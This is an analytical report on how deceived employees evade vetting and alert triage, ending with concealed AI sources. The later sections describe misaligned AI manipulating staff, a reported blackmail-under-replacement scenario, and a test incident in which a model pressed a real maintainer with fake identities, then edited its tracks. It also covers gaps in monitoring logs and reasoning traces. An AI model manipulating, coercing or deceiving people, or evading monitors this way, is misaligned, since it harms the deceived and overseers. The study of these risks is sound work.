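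Whether an alert is read correctly depends heavily on who answers the analyst's question about it. Interviewees at firms that monitor other companies' networks said that analysts often pass doubtful alarms to the customer as a precaution. The customer may reply that it already knows about the activity, and the alarm then counts as false. If the administrator's firm used such a service, an alarm passed to her manager would expose the deception, but if it went to her, as the person responsible for access to the archives, she would confirm that everything was fine.

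For *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) observed five junior analysts at a commercial centre. The analysts thought aloud through 400 investigations of 200 alerts, with two analysts examining each alert. They nearly always looked at the context of the computer involved (97% of investigations), but considered related alerts in only 48%. They took a median of four actions per investigation, and eight when the alert came from an attack the researchers had planted. They often relied on assumptions, and for some alerts they immediately looked for a cue that would let them dismiss the alert. In 24 investigations of harmless alerts, that cue was an error message showing that a web page did not exist.

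Such shortcuts are sensible when the cue is conclusive. A missing page, for example, cannot deliver malicious software. A ticket is less conclusive than it looks, because it shows only that someone, or something, entered a request.

In earlier work, Kersten and colleagues found that analysts who followed a set sequence of steps had 167% higher odds of classifying an alert correctly. At that rate, an analyst who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 80% of the time. But the four steps cover the rule behind the alert, related alerts, the computer's behaviour and evidence of an attack, so an analyst could complete them all without phoning the manager.

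Intuition also plays a large part. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 working analysts six real cases from their own centre and about five minutes for each. The analysts classified 60 of the 72 correctly (83%), but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had set off the alarms. Eleven analysts correctly called it harmless, but only one of them could say why. Some of the others confirmed that it had felt normal. Neither experience nor confidence was reliably associated with good explanations.

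An accuracy of 83% is respectable, and a security team may not care much about explanations if the decisions are right. But while a sense of what is normal works well on familiar alarms, a false ticket from a manager also seems normal. The three analysts who did best compared several sources and looked for related patterns, which might lead them to notice that the manager had no role in the project.

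It is unclear whether false alarms make people miss true ones, although the phrase "alert fatigue" suggests they do. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (Layman and Roden, 2023), 51 volunteers at a US university judged simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The second group took about 40% longer, and a median of 33% of their escalations were correct, compared with 80% in the first group. But they did not miss significantly more of the true alarms. They tended to escalate more of the false ones, and one participant explained that no threat should slip through.

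That is only partly reassuring. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment, by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people got worse at spotting malicious emails as the emails became rarer, and note that the effect appeared only when 99% of the alarms were false. In the worked example above, 99.4% are false. Layman and Roden's volunteers also worked for less than an hour and had a guide with the information they needed to tell true alarms from false ones. An analyst could not tell from the administrator's ticket that it was false.

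Expectations can affect what investigators find as well as how they interpret it. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* describes an experiment in which Dror and Sunde asked 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries to analyse the same file from a work computer. All the examiners were told the same story about a leak of confidential information, but some also received background suggesting guilt or innocence. According to The Justice Gap, a law magazine, those given background suggesting innocence reported the fewest pieces of evidence, and those given background suggesting guilt reported the most. An analyst who reads the administrator's ticket first may therefore search the logs less thoroughly. One who first hears that she has been secretive may find more and take it as evidence against her.

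### Better ranking

Defenders of monitoring can reply that competent teams don't read alerts in the order they arrive. They use software that combines weak signals and ranks alerts so that analysts start with the most suspicious. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on eight collections of alerts from simulated attacks in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They scored each alert by its severity, the number and variety of other alerts near it, the rarity of its type, and whether it recurred at regular intervals. On average, a true alert outranked a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone and 50% for chance.

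The gains were largest where true alerts were rarest. In the collection with the lowest share of true alerts, 44 out of 9,186, an analyst who reviewed the top 10% would find 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts were ranked by severity. In another collection, the analyst would find 50 of 51, compared with about 8. In both, the share of true alerts among those reviewed was roughly ten times the share among all alerts. If ranking worked as well at the firm in the example, its analysts could find nearly all of the 3 true alerts by reviewing about 50 alerts instead of 503, and the phone calls to managers would take about 13 hours a year.

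The ranking might not work as well in these cases, however, because its gains came mainly from detecting clusters of alerts. Attackers who break into a network set off many alerts of different kinds within minutes or hours. Ranking alerts by rarity alone did no better than chance. In the unusual case, the administrator's single grant might set off only one alert, with no others near it to raise its rank. The prolonged case could set off several alerts, but they would be spread over weeks, and Uetz and colleagues tested no window longer than a day. Some of the industry rules they reviewed add up risk over 30 days, which would suit the prolonged case better.

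Ranking also doesn't change r. An analyst who reaches the administrator's alert first, with plenty of time, can still accept the ticket and close the case. Automation could make this error permanent. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI agents that review alerts, describes an existing system that imitates analysts' past actions, closing harmless alerts and escalating critical ones. The paper says that such systems reduce workloads while missing few real threats. But if analysts have been closing alerts about deceived employees as harmless, the software will learn to close them too. A test that treats the analysts' past decisions as correct would then count each of these closures as a success.

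## What happened when vetted people were deceived?

Real cases can test some of these arguments, although none matches the records administrator's exactly. Fraudulent payment requests and false-flag recruitment, in which a spy poses as someone harmless, are familiar human versions of her problem. The U.S. Army's *AT Awareness Month*, for example, warns of fake recruiters who ask for harmless reports first and sensitive ones later. Public accounts of a few other cases and field tests show who or what raised the alarm.

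### Edward Snowden's colleagues

Edward Snowden was a contractor who ran computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. In 2013 he gave journalists classified documents about US surveillance. He knew he was misusing his access, which makes him a malicious insider, whatever the merits of his reasons. Some of the colleagues who helped him did not know what he was doing.

The firmest evidence about Snowden's coworkers is a memo from the agency to Congress, *Congressional Notification*. In it, Bauman (2014) describes a civilian employee who let Snowden reach classified information with the employee's digital certificate, which identifies a user to the network. The employee also typed his password at Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and Snowden secretly captured it. The employee did not know that Snowden planned to disclose anything, but he knew that the agency had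 denied Snowden this access, so he is closer to CERT's negligent guard than to the administrator. Bauman also reports that a member of the military and a contractor lost their access in August 2013, but does not say what they had done.

Snowden may have deceived a larger group more completely. In November 2013 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that he might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their logins and passwords by saying he needed them for his job. Any colleague who believed him and thought the request was proper would have been deceived. Snowden called the report "simply wrong", according to ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014).

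The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) supports Reuters's account of the method. It mentions only "several" co-workers, whom it calls unwitting, so Reuters's figure of 20 to 25 remains unconfirmed. The committee's staff did not interview them and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with Snowden's co-workers.

These colleagues worked with classified systems, so they had passed vetting. Some had higher clearances than Snowden, according to WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data* (2013). Vetting may even have helped him, because an employee might give a cleared colleague a password they would never give a stranger. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Reuters that people with clearances, especially those who have taken a polygraph, are "presumed to be trustworthy".

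The usual indicators pointed to Snowden rather than to the people he used. According to the House Intelligence Committee, managers had repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour, and he had a heated email argument with a supervisor a few weeks before he began copying documents in bulk in July 2012. A reinvestigation completed in May 2011 had nevertheless found nothing against him, but the investigators had not spoken to his former supervisors at the CIA. In 2012 he passed a second polygraph after an inconclusive first one.

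Monitoring also failed to detect the copying. Snowden's job included moving large amounts of data between servers, so the volume did not set off alerts for abnormal network traffic. The agency had also delayed installing its latest anti-leak software in Hawaii, according to WNYC. In 2012, a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive was unusually full and asked him about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties and continued copying files.

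The first article based on the documents appeared on 5 June 2013, nearly 11 months after the bulk copying began. The same day, Snowden's employer reported him to the agency's security office because he had not returned from leave. On 18 June the civilian employee admitted to FBI agents that he had lent his certificate. Bauman does not say when the employee lent it, so it is unclear how long the loan went unnoticed. Once investigators knew whose activities to ask about, they had an answer within two weeks. That fits the argument that people with little to hide will explain what they did if asked, though the employee may also have been afraid to lie to the FBI.

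The agency revoked his clearance in November 2013 even though he had not known about Snowden's plan, and he resigned in January. But he had knowingly broken a rule, so his treatment is a poor guide to what would happen to the administrator if she had followed every procedure.

### Two invented women

Thomas Ryan, a security consultant, created social-media profiles for an invented 25-year-old Navy "cyber threat analyst" called Robin Sage. In less than a month she had nearly 300 connections, most of them experienced security professionals, according to The Washington Times (2010). They included people who worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the agency that runs US spy satellites, and large defence contractors. Many must have held clearances, though nobody seems to have counted them.

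Some of these people disclosed more than they meant to. A soldier posted a photograph from Afghanistan with his exact location embedded in the file, and a satellite agency contractor's profile revealed the answers to his email security questions. Others offered Robin Sage work or asked her to review a technical paper. These are smaller acts than opening an archive, and most did not involve anyone's authorised access to secrets. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily vetted people accept a false identity than of what they would do for the person behind it.

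The profile contained plenty of clues that it was fake. Robin Sage claimed ten years' experience, which meant she had started at 15, and she shared her name with an annual US military exercise. Ryan said he was "pretty much busted on Day Two", because some of the people he approached rang the phone number he had given, asked for an email from a military account or looked for her in university alumni records. But they had no central place to report her, and public comments questioning whether she was real did not stop others from connecting with her.

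Ryan made no connections at the FBI or the CIA. Their staff may have been more careful, or they may have used social media less. In an interview in IT World Canada's *Fake femme fatale shows social network risks*, he said that alumni of the university and school on the fake profile were harder to fool than the intelligence and security communities, because they would not connect with someone they did not remember. Security professionals had no such memories to check the profile against, so they had to rely on it or make enquiries.

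A later test came much closer to the administrator's case. In 2012, Aamir Lakhani and his colleagues had permission to test a US government agency that specialised in offensive cybersecurity and protecting secrets. CIO's *Fake social media ID duped security-aware IT guys* describes how they invented a new employee, Emily Williams, who had 60 Facebook and 55 LinkedIn connections with staff and contractors within 15 hours. Men at the agency then went around the usual channels to get her a work laptop and a higher level of network access than a real new employee would have received.

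These men, like the administrator, gave access to someone who was not entitled to it, but unlike her they bypassed the normal procedure, so they were careless as well as deceived. Lakhani's team posted a link to an electronic Christmas card on Emily Williams's social-media profiles rather than use the laptop. The card let them into the computers of staff who opened it and accepted its prompt. Later they emailed the agency's head of information security a fake birthday card that appeared to come from a colleague, and he opened it.

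The team reached its goals within a week and continued for three months. Lakhani mentions no alarm from the agency's monitoring, even though the agency was already training its staff in security. He did not name the agency, so outsiders cannot check his account. He also works for a company that performs such tests, and his claim that they succeed every time helps advertise its services.

### The colonel on the seventh floor

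Ryan and Lakhani relied mainly on friendliness, but the administrator receives an instruction from someone senior. A test at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, shows how rank can influence people. In spring 2004, 512 randomly chosen cadets received an email from a Colonel Robert Melville telling them to click a link to check their grades. The colonel did not exist, and the email gave his address as the seventh floor of a building that had no seventh floor.

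About 80% of the cadets clicked, including 90% of the first-year students, who had received four hours of security instruction. EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness*, by the test's designer, explains that cadets expected to act on any email from a colonel, whatever the reason. One cadet had doubts but assumed that anything from an Army colonel "must be legitimate". Cadets also cared a great deal about their grades three weeks before the end of term. Final-year students had just received a genuine email about their grades, but the other classes, which had not, clicked about as often.

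The academy repeated the exercise with almost all its cadets in September 2004 and November 2005. Dodge and Ferguson, in *Using Phishing for User Email Security Awareness*, report that most of those who failed had found the emails odd but responded anyway. The timing and subject of the email seem more likely to explain the very high failure rate in the first test than its small sample, which is the explanation Dodge and Ferguson give. Sample size is unlikely to be the main reason, because the test used 512 randomly chosen people, which gives a margin of error of only about 3.5 percentage points either way. The 2005 exercise came within two weeks of security training, but the training appeared to make little difference.

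Cadets are not cleared employees, so the West Point tests cannot show whether vetting makes people harder to deceive. But many cadets found the request odd and still deferred to the sender, which weakens the hope that the same reaction would protect the administrator from an unusual request.

Another military test, in February 2014, had a different result. An Army commander sent a small group of Army employees a false warning about their retirement accounts. According to The Washington Post's *Army pleased its fake phishing got no bites* (2014), nobody fell for it, but it took nearly three weeks to trace the email to him. Even when staff reject a false message, the sender can try again until someone identifies them.

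### Impersonated officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors posing as senior US officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former senior officials. The impostors tried to build rapport with the targets before gaining access to their personal accounts.

In December the bureau revised its timeline after finding similar activity dating back to 2023, according to CyberScoop. The earliest known activity therefore came at least 16 months before the May warning. The impostors posed as White House officials, cabinet members and members of Congress, among others. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025), once the impostors had moved the conversation to an encrypted app, they discussed current events, asked about US policy,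 proposed meetings with high-ranking officials, and requested personal documents or a wire transfer. This progression from conversation to requests resembles the prolonged case, except that these impostors were outsiders.

The best-known person impersonated was Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. In July 2025 an official told Fortune (2025) that the hoaxes had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The State Department still warned all its employees and foreign governments as a precaution. The warnings show that impostors are targeting people in sensitive positions, but they do not describe in detail a vetted person who believed the impostor and caused harm.

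Two later campaigns reached different groups. In July 2026 the FBI described criminals who posed as its staff and used AI-generated videos to target people who had already been victims of fraud. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials* that hackers had also impersonated an employee of the AI company Anthropic. They approached US policy researchers and tried to steal access to their cloud accounts. Some of those researchers may hold clearances, but this is unconfirmed. Proofpoint, which sells email security, discovered the campaigns. Tools that examine incoming messages may therefore find deceptions that tools monitoring employees' behaviour would miss.

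### Who raised the alarm

The table covers the four cases in which people acted on a false belief and an account of the events is public.

| Case | First known doubt | What exposed the deception | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden's colleagues | A fellow administrator asked about his storage | The published leak, then FBI questioning | Nearly 11 months from the start of bulk copying |
| Robin Sage | Recipients checked her story | Recipients individually, then Ryan publicly | Two days for the first sceptics; others kept connecting for weeks |
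| Emily Williams | None that Lakhani mentions | The testers | Three months, when the test ended |
| West Point, first test | Some cadets found the email odd | The testers, by automatic notice | Almost immediate, by design |

Neither vetting nor monitoring flagged the deception in any of the four cases. People were the first to have doubts, and the useful doubts led someone to check the claim itself. Calling Robin Sage's phone number exposed her, but the administrator who asked about Snowden's storage got his answer from Snowden, the person he needed to check.

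These cases do not fairly test modern monitoring. Robin Sage's connections formed on public websites, and Paul Strassmann, a former Pentagon information chief, told The Washington Times that the military's network control centres had no mission to search social-media traffic for security breaches. Recipients of the West Point emails had only to click once. All four cases began before the US government issued its minimum standards for insider-threat programmes in November 2012, and well before Google started using Facade in 2018. Better software might have flagged an unfamiliar laptop on the agency's network or a certificate in use at the wrong desk.

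The evidence against vetting depends less on the date. Clearances did not stop Snowden's colleagues from lending him their access, and the trust that came with his own clearance may have made them more willing. But nobody compared vetted people with similar unvetted people, so these cases cannot show whether vetting makes deception somewhat less common.

### The cases nobody publishes

Public cases are a poor sample of all deceptions. They exclude deceptions that nobody discovers, and organisations seldom publish the ones that monitoring stops early, since little harm has occurred and the details could help future deceivers. The cases that become public tend to be those in which every check failed and the damage was too large to hide. For example, the FBI might never have asked Snowden's colleague about a borrowed certificate if Snowden had not leaked documents.

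An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose two groups of organisations each face 100 deceptions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring stops the deception early | 60 | 5 |
| Someone discovers it after the harm | 10 | 10 |
| Nobody discovers it | 30 | 85 |
| Published cases that monitoring stopped | 1 | 1 |
| Published cases discovered after the harm | 5 | 5 |

The public record can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often monitoring stops deceptions. Suppose monitoring stops 60% of deceptions in Group A and 5% in Group B, but both groups publish the same six cases, only one of which monitoring stopped. A reader who counted those cases would conclude that monitoring stops about one in six deceptions, which is wrong for both groups.

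Field tests avoid part of this problem because the tester knows about every attempt, including those that fail. West Point's 80% is a true rate for those cadets and that email. Ryan's 300 connections can't be converted to a rate because he did not say how many people he approached. Tests also have their own bias, since a consultant has more reason to present a success at a conference than a failure.

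None of these cases shows a vetted employee deceived by an AI acting on its own initiative. In the recent impersonations, people chose the targets and the aims, and AI supplied voices and text. The sample is small, and AI agents with access to internal ticket systems are new, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence about how often it happens. Investigators could also misclassify a real case. If those at the administrator's firm looked no further than the false ticket, they might blame her for carelessness or suspect her manager of lying. They would identify the AI agent as the source only if they traced the ticket to the agent's account.

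## What changes when the source is a concealed AI?

Robin Sage and the colonel at West Point were both false identities that anyone could expose by checking them. An AI system can also deceive an employee by posing as a person. Or it can deceive her under its own name, if she trusts it because her employer approved it. An investigator would have to look for different evidence in each case.

### The impostor and the adviser

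The invented case has so far been one of impersonation, which a phone call to the records administrator's manager would expose.

Suppose the firm gives an administrator an AI assistant to help with tickets. A project team asks her to open "the relevant archives" to a software service, and she asks the assistant which ones those are. For its own ends, the assistant includes an archive that the service doesn't need, and she grants access to all the archives it named. She knows the advice came from an AI and that the firm wants her to use the assistant, but she doesn't know that the advice serves a purpose other than the firm's. She is still a deceived employee, because she believes that the assistant is entitled to advise her and that the grant is legitimate.

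A phone call is much less useful here. Her manager would confirm that staff should use the assistant, and may have no idea which archives the service needs. The assistant would presumably stand by its advice. Someone would have to work out independently which archives are relevant to expose the deception, and that is the task she gave the assistant. Behavioural analytics would be unlikely to flag the consultation either, because consulting the assistant is part of her job.

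Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, argues in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* that trusted tools are harder to question than trusted colleagues. He cites a survey in which 66% of respondents relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and says people have even less reason to check a tool their organisation chose. The survey covers AI output in general, so the figure may be lower for decisions about access to secrets. Zeltser also notes that under a widely used set of security controls, staff learn to recognise phishing, false pretexts and tailgating, all of which involve one person deceiving another.

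An adviser would find it harder than an impostor to ask an employee for secrecy. In the prolonged case, a note asking for secrecy is believable if it seems to come from a manager with a sensitive project. The same request from a workplace assistant would be very strange, because a software tool has no obvious authority to tell the employee to keep things from her manager. But an adviser may not need secrecy, because few people would ask her about her ordinary use of an approved tool.

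### How an AI might manipulate staff

The fullest analysis of this threat is *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, by Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025). They consider an AI company whose staff use a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals contrary to those of its developers or users. They argue that the model would probably try to manipulate employees and would probably succeed unless the company had specific defences, and that the results could be catastrophic.

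The argument for the first claim is that almost any goal is easier to pursue with fewer restrictions. Employees can lift restrictions, and many employees talk to the model every day. Security researchers regard people as the weakest part of most systems. Dassanayake and colleagues also cite experiments in which models behaved strategically. In one set of simulated scenarios where Claude Opus 4 faced replacement, it tried to blackmail an engineer 84% of the time. This shows that a model can choose manipulation when a scenario gives it a strong reason, but the 84% figure doesn't estimate how often that happens in an office.

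They divide manipulation into incentives, persuasion and deception. The table adds what the employee would know and what the existing checks might find.

| Method | How it works | What the employee knows | What the checks might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | The AI offers a reward | That she is misusing her access | A motive, or unexplained money |
| Coercion | The AI threatens her, for example with blackmail | That she is misusing her access | Signs of fear or concealment |
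| Persuasion | The AI changes her beliefs or values by argument, or by exploiting emotion and bias | Possibly that she is breaking a rule | New opinions that she voices to colleagues |
| Explicit deception | The AI makes a false claim | Of nothing wrong | The act, if it is unusual |
| Implicit deception | The AI leaves out facts that would change her mind | Of nothing wrong | The act, if it is unusual |

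The first two methods produce the kinds of insider that vetting was built to find, the last two produce deceived employees, and persuasion can produce either. In one example from the paper, an AI convinces employees that it deserves moral consideration and therefore freedom, and they take up its cause in good faith. If they then knowingly break a security rule, they are not deceived employees. In another example, an assistant builds up a record of useful work and persuades safety researchers that wider access would speed up their research. A researcher who believes false reasons for the access and approves it through the proper channels is a deceived employee.

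Dassanayake and colleagues argue, but do not test, that persuasion and implicit deception "may often appear indistinguishable from helpful assistance". The claim is most convincing for implicit deception, because each sentence the assistant writes can be true. A reviewer reading the conversation afterwards would have to know what the assistant left out and whether the omission was deliberate. The claim is less convincing for impersonation, since a ticket with the wrong sender's name on it contains a false statement that the person named can correct.

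They also warn that an attack may build up over many small interactions and so escape monitoring that looks for single anomalies. The baseline calculations for the prolonged case give this some support, since six false tickets over six weeks barely changed the administrator's totals.

### How persuasive AI systems are

The evidence that Dassanayake and colleagues cite on persuasion comes from several kinds of experiment:

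- In a quiz study from 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk people into particular answers. It did better than human persuaders, whether the answer was right or wrong, although both the persuaders and the people taking the quiz could earn money for doing well.
- In structured debates, GPT-4 outperformed human opponents 64% of the time by using a little demographic information to adapt its arguments.
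- In personalised conversations, GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for two months.
- In a set of safety tests from 2024, models tried to trick participants into actions such as clicking a suspicious link or running code.

The quiz study is more relevant to deception than the conspiracy study because it included persuading people of false answers when they had a reason to answer correctly. In the conspiracy study, the model argued against false beliefs, and changing someone's mind may be easier with good evidence than without it. None of the participants in these experiments was a cleared employee deciding whether to grant access.

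The models are also old, and developers have since released far more capable ones. The research Dassanayake and colleagues cite found that larger models tend to be more persuasive. The figures are therefore more likely to understate than overstate what a current model could do, though safety training may make some models less likely to do it.

Persuasiveness may matter less for deceiving the administrator than these studies suggest. The email that fooled most of the West Point cadets contained no clever argument and did not require AI. In the routine case, a ticket that looks like the others is likewise enough to deceive her. Persuasiveness would matter more in the unusual and prolonged cases, where she may ask questions and the AI has to answer them well enough that she does not call her manager.

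### What a human handler leaves behind

A handler is the person who recruits and directs a spy. Much of the vetting system is designed to detect signs of this relationship. The table compares a typical human handler with the AI agent in the invented case.

| | Human handler | Concealed AI source |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Meetings or messages with an outsider, who may be foreign | Tickets or chats in the firm's own systems |
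| Reward | Often money, favours or flattery | None; the employee is doing her job |
| People approached | Usually few, since each one takes time and could report the approach | Potentially everyone who uses the system |
| What each person does | Often something she knows is forbidden | Possibly one small, ordinary act |

In the first two rows, the AI leaves nothing for a background investigation or continuous vetting to find. The same is true of the human deceivers behind the West Point email and many fraudulent payment requests, who never met or paid their victims. The bigger change is that the AI agent already works inside the firm. A tool that examines incoming messages may catch an outsider's message, but the agent's tickets start in the same system as everyone else's.

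A concealed AI can also approach more people than a human source could. Dassanayake and colleagues note that an AI can work without tiring and deal with many employees over long periods, using what it learns about each of them from routine conversations. Attacks in which people directed an AI give some idea of the scale. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. In a later espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Both campaigns relied mainly on breaking into computers, so they show how fast an AI can work but not how well it can deceive many people at once.

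If an AI spreads its requests among several administrators, each may make only one extra grant. As in the routine case, software that examines one person at a time would flag none of them. A count of each service's new permissions might still reveal the pattern, for example if several administrators open archives to the same service in a week. But the firm would have to keep that count, and most methods for detecting insiders score people rather than services.

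### What the log leaves out

When the administrator follows the assistant's advice, the archive system accurately records that she granted access, but the advice may be stored in another system or not stored anywhere. According to Zeltser, organisations rarely link a conversation with an AI to the action that followed, if they record the conversation at all. He contrasts this with older forms of deception, in which a phishing email stays in an inbox and a call appears in the phone records. He also cites a list of risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, that describes an AI agent as an untraceable influence on the person who performs the final, audited action.

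This gap affects what happens after an alert. In the impersonation version, the administrator can show the analyst a ticket, which leads to the manager and possibly to the agent's account. In the adviser version, she can say that the assistant recommended opening the extra archive, but she may have only her memory of the conversation. An analyst who cannot see that conversation must either believe her or treat the grant as her own mistake, and neither choice leads to the AI.

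A malicious insider could also blame an assistant for advice it never gave. Without a record of the conversation, an analyst cannot tell that lie from an honest employee's account.

The size of the gap depends on the firm. Zeltser's article is a practitioner's commentary and gives no figures on how many companies keep such conversations. Some AI tools save every conversation by default, and firms that use them still have to connect a particular piece of advice with a particular grant.

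### A test that reached real people

Until 2026, most of the evidence that AI systems might manipulate people for their own ends came from simulations. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that models it was testing had tried to deceive real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which seven models tried to get into simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

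In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, a piece of software that anyone can use and propose changes to. It proceeded roughly as follows:

1. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept.
2. It submitted a change that contained malicious code.
3. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change.
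4. When someone challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

The maintainer refused the change. SC Media reports that a 24-year-old outsider had warned him that it contained malware, and that the agent then tried to discredit the outsider using another fake account. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

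The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, or told them to leave real people alone. It is unclear how far Mythos 5 understood that the maintainer was real.

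In a follow-up on that question, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools so that the model could not harm anyone. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They think it was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task.

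Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two never did. A firm's risk may therefore depend heavily on which model it uses. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the improvement may not carry over to real work.

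Like the administrator, the maintainer was doing his normal work when he reviewed proposed changes, and the requests seemed to come from people entitled to make them. But he could read the code, while an administrator who receives a one-line ticket has much less to examine. The people asking for his approval were also strangers, whereas her request would come under her own manager's name or from her firm's own assistant.

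AISI's security monitoring raised an alert because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It did not detect the pressure on the maintainer. As in the earlier human cases, people saw through the deception by checking what they had been asked to accept.

### Why an AI might be easier to catch

An AI source leaves records that a human handler can avoid. A handler can give instructions in a park, but an AI works through computers, so its messages exist as text, and often its reasoning does too. If the administrator's firm keeps these records, an investigator can find out which account created the false ticket and then search for every other ticket from that account. That could expose the whole deception at once, including requests to employees nobody had suspected.

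*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, but found no other case as serious. No organisation could search a human handler's conversations like this. However, the transcripts were no help until someone knew what to look for, and a defence contractor may have neither the transcripts nor the means to search them.

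Records of a model's reasoning need particular care because, The Record reports, Anthropic's own research has often found them inaccurate. Järviniemi and colleagues write that Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions. They still consider access to the reasoning crucial to understanding what happened at AISI. A record of which account created a ticket is more dependable, because it does not rely on the model's own explanation.

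Approaching many people also raises the AI's risk of exposure. Suppose each employee independently has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of checking a request with someone who can expose the AI. If it approaches 50 people, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, compared with 2% for a human handler who approaches only one person. But if the requests are so ordinary that only 1 employee in 1,000 would check, the chance across 50 people falls to about 5%.

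If the AI approaches people one after another and each has a 2% chance of checking, an average of 49 will comply before the first one checks. By then, the harm has probably happened if the AI needed only one grant, but the firm may still be able to stop it if the AI needed all 50. For the check to help, the employee's report must also reach someone who will look for other cases, and the people who saw through Robin Sage had nobody like that to tell.

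### Whether the tests carry over to workplaces

AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only hacking challenges and have no evidence on how far their findings apply elsewhere. An AI that helps administrators with tickets has easier tasks and different instructions, and usually runs with its developer's filters on.

In an experiment closer to office work, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. That result is more reassuring, but the models were older than Mythos 5, and the researchers looked for sabotage of the work, not pressure on colleagues.

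There are also reasons to take the July test seriously. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that some customers and AI company employees use models without the public filters. The models in AISI's test had also had their developers' normal alignment training, which did not prevent the behaviour. Filters against hacking might not help the administrator much, because a false ticket involves no hacking.

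AISI suggests that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. An office agent could face a mild version of this pressure if it can't finish a job without access to an archive and knows who can grant that access. It is unknown whether the agent would then write a false ticket. The July test shows that a model can try to deceive people without being told to, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in workplaces.

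### A risk that falls between two fields

Dassanayake and colleagues want AI companies to explicitly address manipulation of staff in their safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A later trial shows how easily a safety case can omit this subject. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, then compared the draft with guidance on human insiders from the UK's National Protective Security Authority.

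Barrett and colleagues were surprised that the draft safety case did not consider that the AI might have a malign influence on employees, or that it might help someone else get into the company's systems. They concluded that the danger could come from "a witting or unwitting collaboration between AI and humans". The draft did include a measure to stop the agent's explanations from swaying the engineers who review its code, but it had nothing similar for other staff, such as a person who controls access to archives.

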